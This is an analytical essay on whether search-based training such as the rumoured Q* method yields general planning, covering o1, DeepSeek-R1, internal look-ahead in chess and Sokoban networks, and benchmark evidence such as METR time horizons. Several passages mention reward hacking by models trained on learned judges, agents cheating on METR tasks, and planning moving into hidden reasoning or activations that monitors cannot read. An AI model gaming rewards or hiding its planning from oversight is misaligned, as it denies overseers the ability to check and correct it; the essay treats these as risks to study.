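| The activations | The network of the chess program Leela | Numbers that researchers have to decode |

When a system is in use, its search is explicit only if a program around the model carries it out. Search in the model's written reasoning or activations is internal planning. Training on search results may produce a network that looks ahead internally, or one that has only learned which moves usually turn out well. Many systems, including AlphaZero, search in more than one of these places.

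### From Q* to o1

In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning technology code-named Strawberry, previously known as Q*. OpenAI released a preview of o1 that September and the full model in December. The link between Strawberry and o1 is fairly secure, since Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, the page for a podcast interview with three OpenAI researchers, treats them as two names for the same thing. The evidence linking Q* to Strawberry comes from leaks. Even if that link is correct, a project can change its methods in a year, so the design of o1 is weak evidence about what OpenAI had built in November 2023.

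According to OpenAI's outline of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning trained the model to make better use of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. o1 learned to correct mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one was failing. Its accuracy on the AIME, the mathematics exam on which Guan and colleagues tested rStar-Math, rose steadily with computation, both in training and when answering. OpenAI plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling improved accuracy by a roughly similar amount, although the tenth doubling adds 512 times as much computation as the first.

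With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. A program outside the model does the ranking, but it compares finished attempts and does not build a search tree.

OpenAI used a similar method at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. A version of o1 with extra programming training wrote many candidate solutions, and the system used tests and a learned scoring function to choose which to submit. This system earned 213 points, while submitting candidates at random earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model earned 362 points, enough for a gold medal. So the model could often write a good solution that the selection method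 failed to pick.

The announcement does not mention tree search, and outsiders tried to work out whether it was involved. *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, by Rush and Ritter, compares four candidate methods, drawing on published research, conversations with experts and rumours. The simplest is to generate many solutions and train on the correct ones. This scales well, but Rush and Ritter saw no evidence that it teaches a model to plan or correct itself. Process rewards could guide the reasoning as the model writes it, though perhaps not well enough for planning. AlphaZero-style search had the most impressive record in games, but it is complicated, and keeping many branches open takes a lot of computation. OpenAI's comments and the rumours also suggested that OpenAI had not used it.

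The remaining candidate was to train a model on its own corrections. In one version, called Stream of Search, a program runs a tree search and writes out everything it tried, including dead ends, as a single text. A model trained on such texts can learn to abandon a bad line and return to an earlier one without a program to manage the branches. Rush and Ritter noted that this approach had little experimental support and did not claim to have identified OpenAI's method. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argued more firmly that o1 uses no explicit search algorithm and that reinforcement learning improves an implicit search in the model's chain of thought. That fits what OpenAI disclosed, but it is still an inference.

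### What DeepSeek-R1 achieved without a tree

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model and published its method in much more detail. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason from reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples of reasoning to imitate. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and a program gave a reward for a correct final answer and for following the required format. The training used GRPO, which compares each solution's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

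advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If four of the 16 solutions are correct and we ignore the reward for format, the rewards are four 1s and twelve 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This method uses no search tree, no scores for individual steps and no learned value function.

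R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its solutions also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and explore alternatives, using the word "wait" more often as it reconsidered. After further stages of training, the released model, R1, reached 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for a December 2024 version of o1. On the 2025 exam, held after R1's training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. This suggests that R1's 2024 result was not simply due to its having seen the questions.

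R1's written reasoning seems to work differently from making many separate guesses. Taking a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1's developers attribute its advantage to its ability to build on earlier attempts and correct them. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in training and ability, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of revising earlier attempts. R1 also adjusted its effort to the problem, writing fewer than 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest in a set of 366 competition problems.

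DeepSeek's team had tried both process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search. They found process reward models disappointing for three reasons: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, and using a learned judge can lead to reward hacking. Retraining the judge to prevent this would have taken more resources and added complexity.

To use tree search, the team had the model divide its answers into marked steps, searched over those steps with a value model trained beforehand, and then trained both models on the results. Because text has so many possible continuations, they limited the number of branches at each point, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a value model accurate enough to keep improving. Search did help when the model was answering questions, but repeated rounds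 of search and training did not steadily improve the model.

DeepSeek's team cautioned that these failures do not show that the methods cannot work. rStar-Math, published the same month, reported four successful rounds of the same cycle. Its smaller models may have gained more from search, and its code checks removed many bad steps that DeepSeek's value model would have had to recognise. DeepSeek's attempts at pure reinforcement learning had failed on its smaller models, which fell into repetition. The team had more success training small models to imitate R1. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 55.5% of the AIME, slightly more than rStar-Math, but it depended on a far larger teacher model.

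R1 may have picked up some of its reasoning habits from OpenAI models rather than from its own training, because the web pages used to train its base model contained many of their answers. To test this, the developers applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model released before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version, so the method can improve reasoning in a model that had no reasoning text from o1 to imitate.

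R1 is strong evidence that a model can learn to explore and correct its own reasoning without explicit search. But the training still needed a dependable check on the final answer. Where no such check existed, the developers used reward models that judged helpfulness. They did this only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on these scores risked reward hacking. They consider scaling reinforcement learning to tasks such as writing an open problem. So dropping the value function removes one source of error but leaves the main difficulty in the second premise, finding a reliable measure of success for open-ended work.

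### Search written out as text

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, a December 2024 paper from DeepMind, compares explicit search with search written out as text. The researchers trained a language model on chess and other board games until it could predict legal moves, the resulting positions and their values. In one version, a Monte Carlo tree search program used the model to propose moves and evaluate positions, with no game engine to supply the rules. In the other, the model learned to write out a search tree as text and then choose a move.

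Both versions played substantially better than the model did without search, and the system reached grandmaster strength at chess. Because the comparison adds or removes the whole written tree, it is causal evidence that the search improved play, but it does not show which branches affected a particular move. It also does not show that a model would develop this kind of search on its own, because the researchers trained this one on examples.

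*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that gap with a proof about a small, simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network had to find a goal hidden at the end of one branch of a tree. At each step, it received only the identity of its current position and whether that position was a junction, a dead end or the goal. It could move down a branch or back up, and its only reward came from reaching the goal. Repeating a move from the same position ended the attempt.

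The proof shows that reinforcement learning can produce depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before going back to try the next. The network needs two attention heads, components that bring information from earlier in the history to the current position. One tracks the branches already tried at the current junction, and the other detects a failure and triggers the move back up. A network trained first on one-level trees and then on two-level trees can also search deeper ones. If the goal is more often in some branches than in others, discounting later rewards leads the network to try the likelier branches first, much as a value function would direct an explicit search.

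The mathematics specifies the mechanism behind the behaviour here, so no intervention was needed to identify it. But the setting is very forgiving because dead ends are clearly marked, every move is reversible, and the researchers chose a convenient order of training. The network also searches by moving through its environment and reading its own history, so the proof does not show that it could compare whole branches before its first move, as a shop-owner would need to do before signing a ten-year lease.

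### What is known about the models of 2026

The companies that build the strongest models publish little about how those models use search, though they describe some of the programs around them. Google has said that its Deep Think mode explores several ideas in parallel, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, can divide a task among as many as 300 sub-agents. Such parallel work need not be tree search. For example, sub-agents that handle different parts of a job are not competing branches from which a learned value function selects the best.

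OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published enough about their leading models to show whether tree search produced some of the training data, or whether their systems use a learned score to choose among hidden attempts before giving the user an answer. A good answer looks the same with or without these methods. Public information therefore cannot establish or rule out that these models' abilities come from the Q* recipe.

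### Strong chess without search

In chess, a network trained on the results of search can keep much of the benefit without searching during play. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on positions from ten million games. The chess engine Stockfish had searched ahead from these positions to estimate the value of each legal move, which gave about 15 billion examples. The trained network was a Q-function in the strict sense, because it estimated the value of every legal move in a position. It played the move with the highest estimate and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on Lichess, which is grandmaster strength.

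The network never searched during a game, but it had learned from an engine that did. It therefore supports the second half of the opening premise, that developers can train the gain from search back into a model. It is weaker evidence on whether a network could reach that strength if search played no part in its training. The network may play well because it looks ahead internally, or because it recognises features of a position that usually make a move good. Ruoss and colleagues measured its playing strength but did not intervene on its activations, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

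### Look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated this question in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program based on AlphaZero's method. They switched off its tree search and studied only the policy network, which chooses a move in one pass through its 15 layers. The network alone still had a Lichess rating above 2600. Like the DeepMind network, it had learned from search, in this case from records produced by an earlier version of Leela.

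The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, since these were more likely to require look-ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead to the checkmate, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

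Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, which made this possible to test. The researchers altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela's preferred move changed. Then they ran the original puzzle but replaced the activations for a single square with those from the altered version. When they did this at the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example), Leela became much less likely to choose the correct first move. The average effect in one middle layer was large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The same replacement at the most influential of the squares with no obvious connection to the solution would lower 50% only to about 37%.

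They also found an attention head that carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, would have lowered a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a probe, a small model that reads information from activations. It identified the player's move after next with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The evidence that the network uses this information comes from the replacements, since a probe can show only that the information is present.

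This is good causal evidence that a future move influences the present choice. But the experiments followed one line of play on unusually hard puzzles, so they did not establish that Leela compares several lines, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reported evidence that the network can consider more than one branch and that it looks as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The signal at the seventh move was weak, which suggests a limit to how far it looks ahead. The importance of future moves also varied greatly between types of puzzle.

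A network can also find the right move internally and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would have chosen if its computation had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The same look-ahead mechanism was active in these puzzles, and interfering with it still lowered the probability of the correct move. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in most cases Leela chose a quiet move instead.

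The explanation appears to be a learned bias toward safe play in the late layers. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counteract it, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In 97% of them, the part of the network that predicts the game's result had rated the position after the correct move above the one after the move Leela originally chose. An explicit search that compared the two positions would therefore usually have found the correct move. The result also complicates testing, because a system may fail a task even though its activations contain the solution, and a fairly small change may make it succeed.

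### Plans in a puzzle agent and a language model

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) reports a similar kind of planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily get one stuck against a wall. The agent had learned the game by trial and error, with no search program and no separate world model. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the network's activations for each square, which way the agent would later move or push a box across it. The planned routes appeared before the agent carried them out, and the network extended and revised them over repeated rounds of internal computation.

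Bush and colleagues then changed the activations to represent a different route. The agent usually followed the new route, even when that route was longer than the one it would otherwise have taken. This experiment also showed that the internal plan caused the behaviour. Because the agent had not learned from search records, it is a better example than Leela of planning that emerges without explicit search at any stage. But it had only learned to solve Sokoban, where the same rules apply on every level.

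Evidence from language models concerns much shorter plans. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in March 2025, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that activations associated with "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model wrote the second line's first word. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green", it wrote a different line that led up to that word.

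These interventions show that the model had selected a possible ending in advance and that this choice shaped the words before it, which contradicts the idea that language models never plan beyond the next word. However, choosing a rhyme a few words ahead is much simpler than planning a business over several months. The task did not require the model to predict how anyone would respond, and the experiment did not show it comparing the consequences of several long sequences of actions.

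### What follows if planning can be internal

The argument does not depend on explicit search. R1 learned to explore in writing, and the Sokoban agent learned to plan in its activations, both without a search program. The difficulty of running tree search in the real world is therefore less reassuring. However, every plan that researchers have found in activations was short or belonged to a game with fixed rules. The argument also still depends on the third premise, because a model that thinks through a price cut in writing still has to predict how rivals will respond.

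Long plans probably involve more than activations, because a network such as Leela's passes information through a fixed number of layers before it gives an output, which limits how many steps of a calculation it can perform in sequence. Written reasoning removes that limit, because the model can read what it has written and continue from there. A plan that takes weeks to carry out would probably also need notes or some other memory. People could look for these records, although the text might not describe the plan openly.

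A law restricting programs that combine language models with tree search would cover a system that solves the Game of 24 but not R1. A safety test for stored branches would also miss R1, as well as any network that a developer trained with a huge search and then released on its own. Rules and tests would have to address what a system can do, wherever the search takes place.

Explicit trees make oversight easier. Without decoding any activations, an inspector can see which options the program considered, what score each received and where the search stopped, and can remove an option and run the search again. However, the tree does not explain the scores, which come from a neural network, and a tree with millions of branches is too large for anyone to read in full.

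Written reasoning can be easier to read than a large tree, but only while developers keep it readable and make it available. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Its developers later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. OpenAI chose to hide o1's raw chain of thought from users and show them a model-written summary. It gave competitive advantage as one reason. It also hoped to monitor the hidden text for signs of manipulation, and thought this would work only if it did not train the model to make that text look acceptable. A rule against explicit trees could therefore make oversight harder by encouraging developers to move planning into text that outsiders cannot read or into activations that nobody can yet read reliably.

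## How far success in mathematics predicts general agency

The fourth premise is that success in mathematics indicates a general ability to plan. In 2023, nobody could test this directly because the only reported success was at grade-school level. Researchers have since measured AI models on advanced mathematics, software, desktop computer use and unfamiliar games, so they can now see how often these abilities go together.

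### What a mathematics problem leaves out

We have good reason to expect some connection between success in mathematics and general agency. A long proof requires a solver to break a goal into smaller ones, keep track of what it has established, notice when an approach is failing and try another. An agent running a shop needs the same skills. But mathematics problems lack most of the difficulties of running a shop.

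A math problem comes with a stated goal. A retailer who asks an agent to "improve the shop" has not said whether a more pleasant shop with lower profits would count as an improvement, so the agent has to ask or guess. A math problem also contains all the information needed to solve it, and a wrong line of algebra wastes only a little time.

An agent running a shop faces the same difficulties as the retailer choosing a second site, including hidden information, costly mistakes, rivals who respond and delayed feedback. It also needs a long memory, because it may have to keep a promise in November that it made to a supplier in March.

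Mathematical research shares some of these difficulties, since a mathematician has to choose a question and may wait years to learn whether it was a good choice. Test problems leave this out, because an examiner has already picked a question that has an answer.

### One main pattern in the scores

If mathematics and agency depended on unrelated abilities, a model's score on one would be a poor predictor of its score on the other. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a late-2025 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, looked for shared patterns in the results of many models on many benchmarks. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains.

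The first component captured about half the variance. The weights Epoch published for it were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for a graduate-level science test to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Competition mathematics had a weight of 0.28, and SWE-bench Verified, the software issues described earlier, had 0.23. Models that did well on one of these tests therefore tended to do well on the others.

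The second component, which Epoch named "Claudiness", was smaller and only borderline when compared with components from random data. It had positive weights for simulated office work (0.42), two tests of using a desktop computer (0.37 and 0.35) and building factories in a video game (0.33), and negative weights for two tests of vision and for FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

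If this component is real, then among models with similar overall ability, the better agents tended to be worse at the hardest mathematics, which is the opposite of what the fourth premise requires. But the pattern may reflect one company's priorities more than any tension between the skills. Also, few models had scores on every test, so Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This could make models look more alike across tests than they are, and so enlarge the first component.

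### The deep and contingent readings

Epoch described two worlds in which the first component could be large. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

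Test scores can look much the same whether a general ability has improved or each skill has been trained separately. Suppose the pupils at a school get better every year at both mathematics and swimming. They may have become more disciplined, which helps with everything, or the school may have hired a mathematics teacher and a swimming coach. If the school stopped paying the coach and the pupils' swimming kept improving, that would suggest discipline was the cause.

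The fourth premise is strong in the deep world, where a breakthrough in mathematics is also a breakthrough in running a business. In the contingent world, the same breakthrough shows only that developers have found a way to make AI systems better at mathematics, and perhaps that they have the money to make them better at other tasks.

AI has looked like each world at different times. AlphaGo could only play Go. Early large language models, trained only to predict text from the web, beat specialised programs on a wide range of language tasks. Epoch AI took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It found stronger evidence in how much developers spend on training data for particular industries. That spending is still inconclusive, because training on specialised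 data might also improve unrelated skills.

### Correlations and release dates

A separate analysis by Epoch AI measured the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, which is 1 if both tests put models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch's methodology notes swap the last two figures, but only the order given here fits its conclusion that correlations are "nearly as high" across categories as within them.

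If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.79 between two tests means that the model that does better on one also does better on the other about four times in five. At 0.68, it does so about three times in four. Mathematics scores are therefore a useful but fallible guide to which of two models is better at coding.

Much of this agreement may come from time alone. If five models were released a year apart, each better than the last at both mathematics and computer use, the rank correlation between the two skills would be 1, even if separate teams had improved them by unrelated methods. Epoch warns about this problem. A benchmark with results from 2019 to 2025 will tend to correlate with any other benchmark covering those years, because the earliest and latest models differ so much in ability. Benchmarks that cover only recent models may correlate less. Some pairs of benchmarks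 in the analysis also had only five models in common.

Comparing a model with others of similar overall ability partly avoids the problem. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) did this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, and separate versions for software and mathematics. Most generations of Claude were better at software than their general scores predicted, and the recent ones still are. Most were also worse at mathematics than predicted, but that gap may be closing. In May 2026 the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores.

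This evidence counts against the pure form of the deep reading, in which a single ability explains performance on every test. If that were true, every test should rank models in the same order apart from noise, but one company's models keep changing places with their rivals between software and mathematics. A single ability could still explain why models master some tests years before others, because some tests are harder. A mixed view, in which models share a large general ability and training in each field adds skills specific to that field, fits easily with this evidence.

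### How METR measures the length of tasks

Percentages on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because 50% on one test may be harder to reach than 90% on another. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as a common scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model would complete in half of its attempts.

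To find it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an AI agent six times on each task, looks for runs in which the agent cheated, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the probability is 50%. With a β of 0.6, about the average for METR's software tasks, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

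The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. It is often mistaken for the time an agent can work unattended, but agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person does. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

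Long tasks in this suite test one important part of general planning. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals another problem, so an agent can't succeed by following its first plan. But the tasks leave out much of what mathematics leaves out. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None involves other agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers or threaten people, because the debugging tasks require an agent to revise its plans. But a long horizon on these tasks is no evidence of skill at negotiation, since none of them involves another agent.

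The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so models passed through the easier range in those two years.

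The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the added tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

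### Mathematics and computer use in 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the same scale to nine existing benchmarks. Mathematics contests, science questions, software and competitive programming all had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were roughly 50 times shorter, with estimates ranging from 40 to 100. A model that could handle 100-minute mathematics problems could therefore handle desktop tasks of about two minutes.

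These figures are rough, because many of the benchmarks had no measured human times and some published only an overall score, for which METR had to assume a β of 0.6. But these limitations are too small to account for a factor of 50. Success in mathematics in 2025 was a very poor guide to how much useful work a model could do at a screen.

Poor planning may not explain the lag. In one of the two computer-use tests, the developers had found that 75% of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicking is a weaker explanation for the other test, where agents could read a web page's underlying code instead of looking at a picture of it.

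Computer use was improving about as fast as mathematics but was about two years behind. The 50-fold gap between them is between five and six doublings, which take nearly two years at four months each. The time horizon for self-driving, which METR measured by a different method, doubled only about every 20 months. Progress in one field therefore did not reliably predict the speed of progress in another, although METR found no field in which growth had clearly stalled.

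Much of the computer-use gap has since closed, at least on short tasks. In March 2026 OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-5.4* that the model completed 75.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of one of the tests METR had used, compared with 72.4% for people. Most of these tasks take a person only minutes, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a full day of computer work.

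### Results in 2026

By late 2026, results ranged from near-perfect scores in mathematics to much weaker performance on work that companies needed done. The table covers different models and months, so it compares kinds of work, not models.

| Test | What the system has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level problems with checkable answers | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
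| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra) |
| METR's earlier task suite | Complete self-contained software tasks | 12 hours at 50% success, 70 minutes at 80% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Research work inside OpenAI | Complete tasks that employees assigned | About 16 minutes at 80% success, after an adjustment |
| Designing AI evaluations | Produce a test that METR's researchers would find useful | Around the minimum standard (Claude Opus 5.5) |

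When Epoch introduced FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later corrected the set and reduced it to 43. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best models from each other.

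ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a test of agency, because the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. The best score was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and 30% by July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported two scores for the same model. It scored 62.7% with a standard harness used for all companies' models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. Much of the remaining difficulty was therefore in keeping track of a long game, which mathematics problems rarely test and which software around the model could handle. But the games are small worlds with fixed rules, and losing has no serious consequences.

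On METR's tasks, the gap between recent models depends on the success rate required. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figures from METR's data file in October 2026, gives GPT-5.2 a 50% horizon of about 5.9 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 one of about 12. Their 80% horizons are nearly the same, at 66 and 70 minutes, so Opus 4.6 seems to have gained mainly on long tasks that it completes only some of the time. Its 12-hour estimate also has a very wide interval, from about 5 to 61 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observed that nobody could therefore tell whether progress had sped up or the estimate was just noisy. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours, the limit beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

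In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that METR's chart covers only software. He also suspected that much of the recent improvement came from code interpreters, checking programs and harnesses rather than the models themselves. That distinction matters little for danger, because a company would deploy the model with its tools. It matters more for the fourth premise, because tools that run and check code help mainly with questions that code can settle.

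Data from inside AI companies gives much lower figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared METR's trend with records that OpenAI and Google published of their own staff's use of AI agents. At 80% success, the agents could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where the figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Time horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times longer. Longer tasks also needed more supervision. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

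Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. Naam notes that an expert may finish a task up to ten times faster than the people METR times, so the same task counts as shorter inside OpenAI. Even a tenfold difference would leave real work three or four times harder than the benchmarks suggest. Naam also finds that the gap grew between June and October 2026. However, staff choose which jobs to give an agent and may assign harder ones as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it was.

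In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that performance on tasks with checkable results was still growing exponentially, but that models did worse where success depended on judgment. For instance, they fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised press coverage of the evidence.

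In another task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful, but also that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the bar is lower than usefulness or the first statement is exaggerated. Either way, one leading model was only marginal at planning research that nobody could check automatically, while another could solve almost every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4.

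### Puzzles with the names changed

A high score can come from planning or from familiarity with similar problems. PlanBench, a set of tests from researchers at Arizona State University, separates the two by posing the same problems under different names. In its Blocksworld problems, a hand moves one block at a time until the blocks stand in the requested stacks. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but gives every action and relation a misleading name, so picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb". Any Blocksworld solution also solves the disguised version once its steps are renamed. A conventional planning program solves both equally easily because it follows only the rules.

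Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview this way in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). It solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary problems but only 52.8% of the disguised ones. None of the language models without o1's training in reasoning reached 5% on the disguised problems, although the best solved more than 60% of the ordinary ones. Those models evidently relied on knowing how blocks behave. o1-preview did too, but it could work from the rules alone about half the time, unless it had learned the disguised problems from the internet, where they had been public for more than a year.

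More recent tests make memorising less likely. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) replaces the names with meaningless labels, so that "stack" becomes "act3" and "on" becomes "pred7", and does not warn the model about the change. The problems are also larger. PlanBench's contain at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while those in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) contain up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps.

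That study compared three leading language models with three conventional planners, which had 30 minutes for each problem. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the Blocksworld problems, more than Scorpion Maidu, a planner that won one track of an international competition in 2023. In two other domains, where the solution repeats the same pattern of actions, all three language models did at least as well as every conventional planner. The paper's first version, from November 2025, also tested the models of that time on disguised problems. They all solved fewer of these than of the undisguised ones, but the drop was smaller than in earlier research.

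Models have therefore become much better at planning from stated rules, and familiar wording alone cannot explain so large an improvement. This partly supports the fourth premise, because models trained heavily on mathematics and code have also become good at planning in puzzles. But a Blocksworld problem is like a mathematics problem in that the goal is stated, nothing is hidden, and the planner can undo its moves.

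### Why the gap might be closing

The gap between mathematics and agency was about 50-fold for computer use in 2025 and looks much smaller now. Claude's weakness in mathematics also looks smaller, though this is less clear. These changes could reflect growth in a single general ability, if agency requires more of it than mathematics does. They could also reflect separate training, if developers concentrated first on mathematics and code and then on computers and games.

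The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is the best recent evidence for a general ability. The benchmark's games are meant to be new to the player, and scores rose from about 0.5% to 62.7% in six months on a harness with no special help from the model's developer. However, a developer can build thousands of practice games in the same style without seeing the real ones, and outsiders don't know how much of this OpenAI did. Epoch AI points out that this is a general obstacle to using unusual benchmarks to test whether skills carry over to new kinds of work. People outside the companies don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for it.

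On the other side, models lag most clearly where training is hardest. Developers can have models practise mathematics, coding and computer use millions of times with automatic checks, but they can't do this for choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to appear. The results for METR's judgment tasks and for real work at OpenAI and Google fit this pattern well. They could also mean that a general ability has not yet grown enough for the hardest work, so the lag alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The differences between companies are stronger evidence, because they suggest that what a developer works on affects what its models become good at.

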